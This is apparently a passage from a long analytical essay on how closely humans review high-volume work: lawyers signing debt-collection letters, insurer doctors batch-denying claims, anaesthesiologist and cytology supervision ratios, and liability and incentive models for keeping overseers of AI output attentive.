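The lawyer responsible for each suit had to review the original account records personally. The lawyer also had to confirm that the deadline for suing had not passed, that bankruptcy did not bar the claim, and that the debtor's identity and address were correct. To confirm these facts, the lawyer could rely on methods "proven to be historically reliable and accurate", which would presumably include well-tested software. Finally, the lawyer had to log in to the account, which left an electronic record, and certify that the suit complied with the order.

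These terms combine item-level review of the evidence for the debt with process-level supervision of the routine checks. They would also have revealed that nobody in *Bock* had looked at the agreement or the transfer. The terms set no minimum review time, and *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine*, by the law firm Smith Debnam, points out that they bind only the Hanna firm.

### When supervising the process was enough

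The CFPB lost a similar case in Ohio. Between July 2011 and October 2017, the law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis sent 4.2 million demand letters on paper headed "Attorneys at Law". Lawyers did not review every account before the letters went out, or form a view on whether each debt was valid. But Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved. They wrote the letter templates, vetted the creditors, sampled account documents and set the criteria vendors used to screen out accounts. They also trained the staff and enforced the firm's policies, and the firm ran routine audits.

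Spending one minute on each account would have taken 70,000 hours, or more than five lawyers working full time for the whole period. The firm had about 60 lawyers at the time of the trial, so it could have done this, but *Nielsen* suggests that such a quick look would have added little.

An advisory jury had found the letters misleading, but Nugent overruled it. He also gave no weight to the CFPB's expert, who had surveyed 634 people. Of those shown the real letter, 40% believed that a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those shown a version that said "collection services" instead of "attorneys at law". Nugent objected that the survey never asked what people meant by "reviewed". The criticism is fair, but a gap of 20 percentage points still suggests that the heading influenced some readers. The expert had delegated the survey's interviews, recruitment and programming, and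 testified that he was "meaningfully involved" because he supervised the people who did this work.

*Bock* and *Weltman* are fairly easy to reconcile because the signatures meant different things to the debtors. In *Bock*, Gulko certified by signing the lawsuit that he had read it and looked into the claim. Weltman's letters carried only the firm's name, mentioned no legal action and did not say that a lawyer had reviewed the account. The firm required a lawyer to review an account before it sued.

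| Case | Document | Name on it | What the lawyers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clomon* | Letter | Individual lawyer | Approved the form and procedure | Misleading |
| *Nielsen* | Letter | Individual lawyer | Checked the data for a few seconds | Misleading |
| *Lesher* | Letter | Law firm | Did not review the account | Misleading |
| *Bock* | Lawsuit | Individual lawyer | Compared two screens for four seconds | Misleading |
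| *Hanna* | Lawsuit | Individual lawyer | Allegedly skimmed for up to a minute | Settled |
| *Weltman* | Letter | Law firm | Designed and supervised the process | Not misleading |

*Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (2011) is harder to reconcile with Nugent's ruling. In that case, the appeals court that covers New Jersey held that a law firm misled a debtor by using its letterhead when it was not acting in its legal capacity. Nugent also found that Weltman was not practising law when it sent its letters, yet he ruled in its favour. The two decisions differ on what a law firm's letterhead implies when no lawyer has considered the individual case. Separately, Nugent based his decision on the CFPB's lack of evidence that the references to attorneys affected anyone's decision to pay.

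A firm might try to avoid the problem by admitting that nobody has reviewed the account. The letter in *Lesher* had such a disclaimer on the back, but the court disregarded it because it contradicted the front. Pressler's first letter to Bock also had one. McNulty compared such letters to René Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe".

If this reading is right, a company could truthfully say that its lawyers designed and audit an AI agent that writes to customers, but putting a lawyer's signature on every letter would be misleading unless the lawyer had considered each case.

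### Unread claims and unread scans

The figure of 1.2 seconds for each of Cigna's PxDx denials comes from a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, based on company documents. The insurer's doctors reportedly signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. An internal spreadsheet listed how many cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the numbers represented denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

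Patients have a stronger claim to a review than Bock had. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy and to apply medical expertise. Cigna, which disputes the report, says the system handles claims for routine, low-cost screenings, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is a good reason to approve claims quickly but a weaker reason to deny them quickly, because a wrong denial can leave the patient with the bill. Cigna might still argue that comparing a procedure with a list of diagnoses takes no medical judgement.

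Cigna allowed more time for other decisions. According to a later ProPublica article (republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance), its dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues protesting that they could not do the job well in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours, instead of 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

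The radiologist Rajashakher Reddy, whose Atlanta company read scans remotely for hospitals, was criminally convicted for signing reports without looking at the scans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2011), he signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months, but computer records showed that he had viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. He therefore viewed the images for at most about 8% of the reports. Assistants who were not qualified to interpret the scans had looked at most of them, and staff sometimes signed for him. A jury found him guilty of 29 counts of fraud (Ridley, *Teleradiology firm executive convicted of fraud*). He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and had to pay more than $900,000 in restitution, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

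After the indictment, representatives of Reddy's company called it an administrative matter that had not affected patient care, according to Becker's Spine's *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned on Fraud Charges*. Even if that was true, the hospitals had received reports with a doctor's signature but no doctor's conclusions. We can learn little from the conviction about how fast a genuine reading may be, because Reddy mostly did not look at the images. Fraud also requires intent to deceive, whereas a debt collector can usually violate the FDCPA without it.

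### Why there is no minimum number of minutes

Courts have passed up chances to set a minimum review time. The appeals court in *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003) declined to "declare a minimum standard" for a lawyer's review. McNulty stated a general principle and left the details to later cases. He did not need to draw a precise line, because "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it". The Hanna firm argued that a law without a specific standard was too vague to enforce. The court replied that lawyers commonly understand that skimming for typing errors is not meaningful involvement. That reply is plausible for extreme cases, but it offers little guidance to a lawyer who spends three minutes on each file.

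A minimum time would also be easy to evade. Computer records exposed both Gulko and Reddy, and researchers have used similar records to time judges' review of search warrants. But such records are better at showing that a review did not happen than that it did. A file left open for ten minutes produces the same record whether or not the lawyer reads it. And the time a competent review takes depends on what the reviewer already knows and how complicated the file is.

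Some courts have instead specified what the reviewer must look at. When *Miller* returned to the trial court, the judge held in 2009 that the lawyer should at least have reviewed the credit card agreement and the store's own file on its attempts to collect the debt. The Hanna settlement also lists documents to review. Such a list implies a rough minimum time per suit, and therefore a minimum number of reviewers. If reviewing the documents took five minutes per suit, the Hanna firm's roughly 84,000 suits in 2010 would have required about 7,000 hours, or three to four lawyers working full time. The firm had at least eight lawyers, but it allegedly left most of the signing to one.

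## How many cases can one clinician supervise, and do higher ratios harm patients?

Courts declined to set numerical limits for lawyers, but US health regulators cap how many operations one anaesthesiologist can direct at once, how many cervical smears one person can screen in a day, and how many trainee doctors one teacher can oversee. Most of these caps came more from payment rules or political bargaining than from evidence about patients. The best evidence on patients comes from anaesthesia, where a large study found slightly more deaths and complications when the supervising physician covered more operations at once. Other studies found no difference in patient outcomes whether or not a physician supervised the anaesthetist.

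### Four operations at once

In the United States, someone trained in anaesthesia stays with the patient throughout an operation. This is usually a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee, while a physician called an anaesthesiologist directs several of them in different rooms, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*.

Medicare calls this *medical direction* and pays the physician for it only if they direct no more than four operations at a time. The rule belongs to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022). Under its text, which PocketLaw's *Conditions for payment* reproduces, the physician must do seven things for each patient:

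1. examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
3. take part personally in the most demanding parts of the plan, including, where applicable, induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (bringing the patient round);
4. ensure that a qualified person carries out whatever the physician does not;
5. monitor the anaesthetic at frequent intervals;
6. remain physically present and available for emergencies;
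7. provide whatever anaesthesia care the patient needs afterwards.

The physician alone must document having performed these duties, including being present at induction and emergence, according to FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*. A physician directing four operations ordinarily can't treat anyone else, though the policy of Children's Hospital Los Angeles (2018) mentions a narrow exception for a short emergency in the immediate area. The cap therefore comes with a list of personal duties, as the Hanna settlement came with a list of documents, and a physician may be unable to perform those duties even with fewer than four operations.

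The limit of four operations at once has more to do with money than with safety. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, describes medical direction as "a billing distinction". Under an older Medicare Carriers Manual, a physician received half the usual fee for each operation they directed, so directing two similar operations earned as much as performing one alone, and directing four earned twice as much. If the physician covers a fifth room, Medicare treats the work as a lower category, "medical supervision", and pays less for it, though the physician has not necessarily broken a safety rule.

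A separate Medicare rule requires a physician to supervise nurse anaesthetists but doesn't limit how many one physician can supervise. State governors have been able to opt out of the rule since 2001, and 25 have done so, according to KevinMD's *Opt-out states and physician-led anesthesia care explained* (2026). The article, which argues for physician-led care, points out that nearly all states still require some oversight under their own laws.

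### A hundred slides a day

Cervical screening is closer to document review, because one person looks through a long series of similar items for a rare fault, in this case abnormal cells on microscope slides. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories they work for. CMS (2015), the federal agency that runs Medicare, calls this an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a performance target.

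Under the text reproduced by OMB.report, a laboratory scales the limit in proportion to an eight-hour day, so someone who spends four hours at the microscope can examine up to 50 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes each. Supervisors do not have to count slides they recheck after someone else has examined them toward the limit.

Each screener also has a personal limit, which can be lower. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets it based on that person's performance, and CMS (2017) does not accept a single limit for the whole laboratory. The supervisor judges performance by reviewing 10% of the cases that the screener called negative, because any missed cancer would be among the negative cases. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months, as Roberson (2012) noted in comments to a federal advisory committee on behalf of screeners.

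Of the medical limits described here, only this one ties a person's workload to a measure of the share of errors they catch, so a screener who misses too many gets fewer slides. The measure is imperfect because it compares the screener with a supervisor who can also be wrong, but a law firm or insurer that only counts approvals has no comparable measure.

The figure of 100 is more arbitrary. Congress called for national limits in 1988, after newspapers reported on laboratories where overworked screeners had missed cancers, and regulators then had to choose a number. New York's health department has since proposed a lower limit. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would allow 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, or 100 slides if the total includes other types. A New York screener who read 80 gynaecological slides would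 have at least six minutes for each, 25% more than the federal rule guarantees.

### Trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Medicare normally pays a teaching physician for a service performed by a resident (a qualified doctor still in specialist training) only if the teacher was physically present for the important parts. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns, and Residents* (2024) describes an exception for simpler visits in approved primary care programmes. Under this exception, residents with more than six months of training can see patients alone, and a teacher can direct up to four residents at once, according to FindLaw.

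The teacher must stay close enough to be immediately available and, under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), must have no other responsibilities at the time. They must also review each patient with the resident during the visit or straight after it. The one-to-four ratio is therefore meant for a supervisor who is doing no other work. Webb, the lawyer in *Hill*, had only one junior colleague to supervise on the disputed letter, but he was also running a law firm.

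States decide how closely physicians must oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. As of 2024, a Texas physician could delegate prescribing to the equivalent of seven full-time practitioners. The state raised that limit in 2013, in a bill that associations of doctors and nurses negotiated. Missouri required the physician to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks, and 20% of charts in which the nurse prescribed controlled drugs. Tennessee required physicians to review 20% of charts every 30 days.

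| Rule | What it counts | Limit | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, anaesthesia | Operations under way at one moment | 4 | Payment |
| Medicare, primary care teaching | Residents at one moment | 4 | Payment |
| Federal, smear screening | Slides per person in 24 hours | 100, or a lower personal limit | Safety law, with personal limits based on measured performance |
| Texas, delegated prescribing | Full-time practitioners | 7 | Negotiation |
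| Tennessee, chart review | Share of charts in 30 days | At least 20% | State regulation |

Requiring a physician to review 20% of charts ensures that the physician reads some of them, which a limit of seven practitioners per physician does not. But the work grows with the number of patients. If seven practitioners each saw 20 patients a day, 20 days a month, they would produce 2,800 charts a month. Reviewing a fifth of them at three minutes each would take 28 hours, which is possible for a physician with a day a week to spare but unlikely for one with a full clinic.

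There is little evidence that any particular percentage is right. *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) studied states that had let nurse practitioners work without physician oversight and found no sign of harm in malpractice payouts or disciplinary reports. But few injured patients sue, so these records could easily miss a modest increase in harm.

### What happened to 578,815 surgical patients

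*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct study of ratios. Burns and colleagues analysed major operations, excluding heart surgery, on 578,815 adults at 23 US hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. They used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations, on average, each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering at once during the patient's operation. If the anaesthesiologist covered two operations during the first hour of a two-hour operation and four during the second, the average was three.

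They then sorted the patients into four groups. The smallest was the 48,555 patients whose anaesthesiologist covered only their operation. The main comparison was of how many patients in the other three groups died within 30 days or had a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

| Operations covered on average | Patients | Death or major complication | Absolute increase | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
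|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 0.19 points | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 0.69 points | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

In relative terms, the rate was 4% higher in the middle group and 14% higher in the group with the busiest anaesthesiologists. If the workload caused the whole difference, moving patients from the lightest of these three workloads to the heaviest would lead to one more death or major complication for every 145 patients moved, or about 460 more among the 67,010 patients in the busiest group. The busiest group also did worse than the middle one, with an odds ratio of 1.10, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*.

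These rates combine deaths with complications, so we can't use them to work out how many more patients died.

The patients were not assigned to these groups at random, so Burns and colleagues used *propensity score matching*. They estimated how likely each patient was to end up in each group, using recorded facts about the patient, the operation and the hospital, and then compared patients with similar likelihoods. For example, a 70-year-old with heart disease who has a long bowel operation is compared with similar patients instead of with healthy 30-year-olds having a knee repaired.

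Matching can't correct for facts that nobody recorded. An anaesthesiologist might cover four rooms on a day when the surgical teams and recovery wards were also short of staff, and those other shortages might cause the harm. But Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that anaesthesiologists want to reserve four-room coverage for situations they consider safe. If they succeeded, and the records did not fully capture which patients were low-risk, the study would underestimate the effect of covering four rooms.

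The steady rise across the three groups makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the difference is only 0.69 percentage points, so a moderate unmeasured difference between the groups could account for much of it. The study also left out operations in which trainees did a quarter or more of the anaesthesia work, and had no data on anaesthesiologists who covered more than four rooms.

Even taken at face value, the effect is modest for such a large change in workload. One likely reason is that a trained clinician stayed with every patient and could handle most problems without the anaesthesiologist. Giving an overseer more cases should do more harm when the people or systems doing the work are less able to notice their own mistakes.

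### Studies that found no effect of supervision

A 2016 study by Negrusa, Hogan and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They examined 5.7 million anaesthesia cases and found that the odds of a complication did not depend on how tightly a state restricted nurse anaesthetists, or on whether a nurse, an anaesthesiologist or a team gave the anaesthetic. Mathias reports in *Effect of practice restriction, physician supervision on anesthesia patient safety* (2016) that complications did vary with the patient's characteristics and other illnesses, and with the procedure.

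The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology (AANA), whose members would benefit from looser supervision rules, promotes the study. AANA's *Quality of care*, a fact sheet that defends safety research "funded by the AANA", lists it among the key evidence. The consultancy Lewin Group also relies on it in a report prepared for the association and hosted by its New York affiliate, NYSANA. The association's interest in the result doesn't make it wrong.

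More importantly, Negrusa and colleagues compared types of arrangement and state laws, and did not count how many rooms each anaesthesiologist covered. A physician directing two nurses and a physician directing four could both count as a team. Their data were commercial insurance claims from 2011 and 2012, which would include few patients over 65. They looked for complications of anaesthesia, while Burns and colleagues counted a much wider range of harm after surgery.

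The two results are still hard to reconcile, because if having a physician supervisor made no difference, spreading that supervisor over more rooms should make none either. Billing records might explain part of the gap. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) cites research showing that anaesthesiologists are affiliated with many hospitals that bill all their cases as nurse-only. If they helped with some of those cases without being recorded, the nurse-only group would look safer than unsupervised work is. The AANA replies that the median such hospital has half an anaesthesiologist for 2.3 nurse anaesthetists, so physicians probably had little to do with most cases. Nurses with a busy supervisor may also sometimes wait when a nurse working alone would act at once, but neither study tested this.

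Earlier research is similarly divided. A study of 481,440 Medicare hospitalisations found no additional harm when nurse anaesthetists worked without physician supervision; the nurse anaesthetists' association (AANA) paid for it, according to RTI International. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Outcomes Research* (2021) emphasises a study of 194,430 operations in Pennsylvania, in which the odds of death were 8% higher without an anaesthesiologist. The AANA objects that the study could not identify who gave the anaesthetic in most of the cases without an anaesthesiologist. It also objects to counting deaths up to 30 days after surgery, since anaesthesia rarely causes deaths that late. The second objection would also apply to the study by Burns and colleagues.

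Both associations cite the same review in their favour. In 2014 researchers for Cochrane, an independent organisation that assesses medical evidence, found six usable non-randomised studies covering more than 1.5 million patients, and could not say which kind of provider was safer. The ASA presents this as a failure to show that nurses are safe on their own, while the AANA presents it as a failure to show that physicians are better. A later British review, *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, reaches much the same conclusion as Cochrane, because differences between patients are so hard to adjust for.

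There is fair evidence that supervising more rooms at once slightly worsens patient outcomes, but there is no agreement on what the supervisor's presence achieves.

### When two rooms need the same person

An anaesthesiologist can have plenty of spare time on average and still be in the wrong room. Suppose that each operation needs the anaesthesiologist for a share $q$ of the time, at moments unrelated to those in other rooms. With $n$ rooms, the average load is $nq$, and the chance that at least two rooms need the anaesthesiologist at a given moment is

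$$1-(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

If each room needs the anaesthesiologist 10% of the time ($q$ = 10%), four rooms take up 40% of the anaesthesiologist's time. But two or more rooms need attention at once for 5.2% of the day, or about 25 minutes in eight hours. Going from two rooms to four doubles the load and makes these clashes five times as common.

Real operating rooms are worse because several patients can need the anaesthesiologist at once. Many hospitals start their first operations at the same time, and every patient needs an induction. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, found that the first cases of the day each needed the anaesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes. If one anaesthesiologist had four patients ready together and no colleague could help, the fourth would wait 66 minutes, even though all four inductions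 would take only 88 minutes of an eight-hour day.

| Rooms per anaesthesiologist | Average load if each room needs 10% | Time when two or more rooms need attention | Wait for the last patient if all start together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | None |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0% | 22 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 2.8% | 44 minutes |
| 4 | 40% | 5.2% | 66 minutes |

Epstein and Dexter used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a large Philadelphia hospital. They marked the minutes when an anaesthesiologist had to be present, such as during induction, emergence and turning a patient over. They also marked serious physiological events, such as ten minutes of very low blood pressure, but the scheduled tasks took up most of the marked time. They then calculated how often there would have been too few anaesthesiologists for at least five minutes, assuming any free one could step into any room.

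This would have happened on 35% of days with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% with one for every three. Almost all the peaks came at or before 8 a.m. A French simulation by Paoletti and Marty had predicted this pattern. In their model, the risk with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms ranged from 14% to 87%, and was higher in small surgical suites and where operations were short. Adding one unassigned anaesthesiologist who could help where needed greatly reduced the risk.

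Staggering the first operations helps too. Epstein and Dexter found shortages on only 14% of days at a ratio of one to three when they left out everything up to 8 a.m. That rose to 62% when they included cover for lunch and other breaks, so a hospital that cut its anaesthesiologists would have to spend some of the savings on relief staff.

Often these shortages delay an operation a little rather than injure the patient. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought that an experienced nurse anaesthetist could manage a straightforward induction with the physician nearby. Leaders of the ASA wrote to the journal to object to the study's method and its account of the regulations (Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, 2012, *Flawed Model Misrepresents the Impact of Anesthesiologists to Patient Safety*). But Medicare's conditions require the physician to take part in induction and emergence where applicable.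 With one physician supervising three rooms, a hospital trying to start every room on time would regularly have to choose between delaying a patient and breaking those conditions.

This may also partly explain why Burns and colleagues found an effect at all. They averaged the number of rooms over each operation, and an average of three rooms could include a few minutes when two patients were in trouble at once. They did not record whether this happened, so the explanation is unproven.

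AI agents that stop and wait for approval before making a payment or deleting a file are more like operating rooms. If a company starts 20 of them at nine o'clock and they all reach their first payment by ten past, the overseer will be overwhelmed for a while even if the rest of the morning is quiet. Staggered starts and a shared pool of reviewers should help for the same reasons as in a hospital. The insurance clinician's 400 denials, by contrast, can sit in a queue, so the average time per file determines how many get checked.

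### Faster reading and missed findings

Slides and scans can wait, so the danger is that clinicians read them too quickly. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and then at twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose sharply, from 10% to about 27%, though this was a small pilot and the radiologists knew they were reading unusually fast.

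An overloaded reviewer can sometimes catch more errors by working faster. Suppose those figures applied to the insurance clinician, who would catch 90% of errors at six minutes a file and 73% at three minutes. In six hours, the clinician could check 60 of the 400 denials at the slower pace or 120 at the faster one. The slower pace would catch 13.5% of all the day's errors, and the faster pace would catch 22%. The faster pace catches more only because the unread denials would otherwise go out unchecked. In a radiology department, where someone has to read every scan, the same change of pace would nearly triple the major misses.

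In cervical screening, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed higher volumes when a machine helps. In 2003 it approved an imaging device that scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas for a screener to examine. If any of them looks abnormal, the screener examines the whole slide. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the FDA let screeners who used the device handle up to 200 slides a day, and set a limit of 170 for a rival device five years later. At 200 slides in eight hours, a screener averages 2.4 minutes per slide, including any full examinations.

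Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that screeners using the first device became significantly less accurate when they screened more than 100 slides a day, half the FDA's limit. The device reduced how much of each slide a person had to look at, but it did not double the number of slides a person could screen well.

Regulators have since made the limit depend on how much of each slide the screener examines. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, as one if they examine the whole slide, and as one and a half if they do both. CMS (2017) keeps the maximum for full manual examination at 100 slides. A screener can therefore examine up to 200 slides if the machine's selections all look normal, but only 66 if every slide also needs a full examination.

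## Who is liable when the overseer misses an error?

When a supervisor misses a colleague's error, the injured person can usually claim compensation from the organisation that employs both workers, even if the supervisor was careful. Supervisors are mostly liable for their own failures, such as neglecting to supervise or billing for supervision they never did. AI agents complicate this because they are not employees, and a developer's contract may leave the final decision to the user.

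### Five ways to pay for someone else's mistake

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Dias v. Brigham Medical Associates* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a medical practice could be vicariously liable whether or not it could control how its doctors treated patients. A supervisor who is only a senior colleague is not normally vicariously liable. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a housing discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that a salesman's conduct could make his company vicariously liable, but that the right to control him was not enough to make the company's owner and president liable.

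A claim for *negligent supervision* depends on the supervisor's own carelessness. In *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital* (1992), the physician on call to supervise trainee obstetricians stayed at home, available by telephone, and a baby was injured during delivery before he arrived. An expert for the family said he should have phoned in to ask about the patients. The physician argued that he owed the family no duty because the mother had never been his patient, but North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim go ahead.

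Surgeons once faced a stricter rule. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), a hospital intern put too much silver nitrate, a routine protection against infection, into a newborn's eyes, and the child lost the sight of one. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court compared a surgeon in the operating room to the "captain of the ship" and held that a jury could find the obstetrician liable for the intern's mistake even if he had done nothing wrong himself. Charitable hospitals in Pennsylvania were then immune from such lawsuits, so the family might otherwise have had nobody to sue who could pay. Many courts have since dropped or narrowed the rule. Texas rejected it in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case in which nurses miscounted the sponges and one stayed inside the patient. Texas courts instead ask whether the surgeon actually controlled the nurses' work.

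*Professional discipline* puts the supervisor's licence at risk even if no client sues. In *Attorney Grievance Commission v. Kimmel* (2008), Maryland's highest court suspended two partners in a Pennsylvania firm for supervising an inexperienced lawyer too loosely. They had put her in charge of a new office in Maryland, and courts there later dismissed dozens of her cases.

Finally, billing the government for supervision that did not happen can violate the False Claims Act. In *United States v. Mackby*, the owner of a physical therapy clinic billed Medicare under the number of his father, a doctor who took no part in the treatment. In 2003 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $729,000, although the government had lost about $58,000. The government had to prove intent to deceive in the criminal case against the radiologist Reddy, but it doesn't have to under the Act, which also covers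 people who ignore an obvious risk that a bill is false.

Vague rules can protect a supervisor from this kind of claim. In *Donegan v. Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City* (2016), a nurse anaesthetist alleged that anaesthesiologists had billed for medical direction without being present at emergence from anaesthesia. The practice won because Medicare had not defined emergence, and the practice could reasonably think emergence continued in the recovery room. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, courts must ask what the defendant actually believed, so a reading that lawyers come up with afterwards no longer helps.

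Suppose a physician countersigns a nurse practitioner's note without reading it, and the note both prescribes penicillin and records that the patient is allergic to it. The signature is good evidence of carelessness, but a patient who sues for negligence must also show that a proper reading would probably have prevented the harm. If the physician signed two days after the patient took the drug, reading the note would not have prevented the harm.

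| Route | Must the supervisor be at fault? | Effect of signing an unread chart |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | No, but normally only the employer pays | None, since the employer is liable for the employee's negligence anyway |
| Negligent supervision | Yes | Evidence of carelessness, but the patient must also prove that reading would have helped |
| Captain of the ship | No | None, since the rule depends on control of the operating room |
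| Professional discipline | Yes | Can be misconduct even if nobody is hurt |
| False billing | Yes, at least recklessness | Can create liability if the payment depended on a real review |

### Does liability make people check?

Checking takes effort on every item, but most penalties arrive only if the item contains an error that someone later discovers and traces to the overseer. Let $k$ be the cost to the overseer of checking one item, $L$ the penalty for a missed error, and $d$ the chance that a missed error leads to that penalty. As before, $p$ is the share of items with an error and $s$ is the catch rate. An overseer who cares only about money and effort will check an item only if

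$$psdL > k.$$

In medicine $d$ can be very small. Localio and colleagues (1991) estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries to patients in New York hospitals led to a malpractice claim. Suppose that $d$ is 2% for the insurance clinician, who catches 80% of errors and values the six minutes spent on a file at $12. If the AI system is wrong 2% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $37,500 for checking to be worth the clinician's time.

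| AI error rate | Penalty at which checking pays | Errors missed per day if reviewers check all 400 files | Errors missed per day if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $37,500 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.2% | $375,000 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.02% | $3,750,000 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

Each tenfold improvement in the AI makes the penalty needed to get an overseer to check carefully ten times larger, so it soon exceeds what most people could pay. Insurance usually covers malpractice awards, which further weakens the incentive to check. The judge in *Hill v. Workday* barred the firm from paying the supervisor's fine, so the supervisor was personally responsible for it.

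The last two columns are more reassuring, because they show that an AI system that is wrong 0.2% of the time lets through fewer errors with no checking than one that is wrong 2% of the time with every file checked. So the weaker incentive is not by itself a good reason to prefer a worse system. But the weaker incentive is a serious problem when the rare errors are very harmful, or when a single fault can spoil a whole day's files.

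Employers who reward accuracy instead of punishing mistakes have the same difficulty. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call it the "human-AI contracting paradox". As Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains, a firm may want people to check an AI's work but find it too expensive to keep them alert. The firm might then reasonably delay using the AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

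Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In the simplest form of their model, the overseer chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which is also the catch rate, and this effort costs the overseer $e^2/2$. Suppose the firm pays a reward $R$ for each correct output. Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so a little more of it raises the overseer's expected reward at a rate of $Rp$ and costs $e$. The overseer therefore stops at $e = Rp$, and a firm that wants a catch rate of 80% must offer

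$$R = \frac{0.8}{p}.$$

At an error rate of 2%, the reward is 40, about 125 times the 0.32 that the effort costs the overseer. At 0.2%, it is 1,250 times that cost. Nearly all of the money goes to the overseer for outputs that the AI got right by itself. A better formula can slow the increase, but Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost still grows without limit as the error rate falls. Random spot checks don't help, because the AI gets most of the checked items right.

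These results depend on strong assumptions. The overseer is perfectly rational, knows how often the AI is wrong, and cares only about pay and effort. The firm cannot observe effort, although the computer records in the debt-collection cases showed that a firm can sometimes tell when an overseer made almost no effort. Pay can't fall below zero, so the firm can withhold a reward but cannot fine anyone. Legal liability makes fines possible. In the same example, a fixed salary of 0.48 and a large fine for each missed error would produce an 80% catch rate however rare errors became, because the fine would grow as errors became rarer but the overseer would owe it less often. This works only if the overseer can pay the fine.

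According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone cannot keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails. This doesn't follow from the model, because the overseer in it has no professional norms. Many doctors and lawyers check work because they care about their patients or their reputations, and we would need experiments to learn how attentive that keeps them when errors are rare.

Evidence on how people respond to liability is limited. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied US military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for negligence. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability therefore seems to make doctors provide more care, though the extra care may not be useful. The study did not examine how doctors review other people's work. *When Thinking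 Pays Off* (2025) cites evidence that paying people for results improves their performance in traditional settings, but describes the role of incentives in human-AI collaboration as largely unexplored.

### Penalties and rewards that do not depend on rare errors

One solution is to reward overseers for finding *seeded errors*, faults that the organisation deliberately puts into the work. In the model of Yin and colleagues, if 5% of items contain a seeded error and the overseer earns a bonus of 16 for correcting one, the overseer again chooses an 80% catch rate. The bonuses cost the firm an average of 0.64 per item, twice the cost of the effort, whether the AI is wrong once in fifty files or once in five thousand. The overseer must not be able to tell seeded errors from real ones. Before sending decisions to patients, the insurer would also have to remove any seeded false denials that the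 clinician missed.

Another approach is to punish the failure to review, as professional discipline and the debt-collection cases do. Bock's collector lost even though the debt was real. Under this approach, the expected penalty does not fall as the AI improves, as long as somebody inspects the records. In practice, though, an error often prompts the inspection, as the citation of a nonexistent case did in *Hill*.

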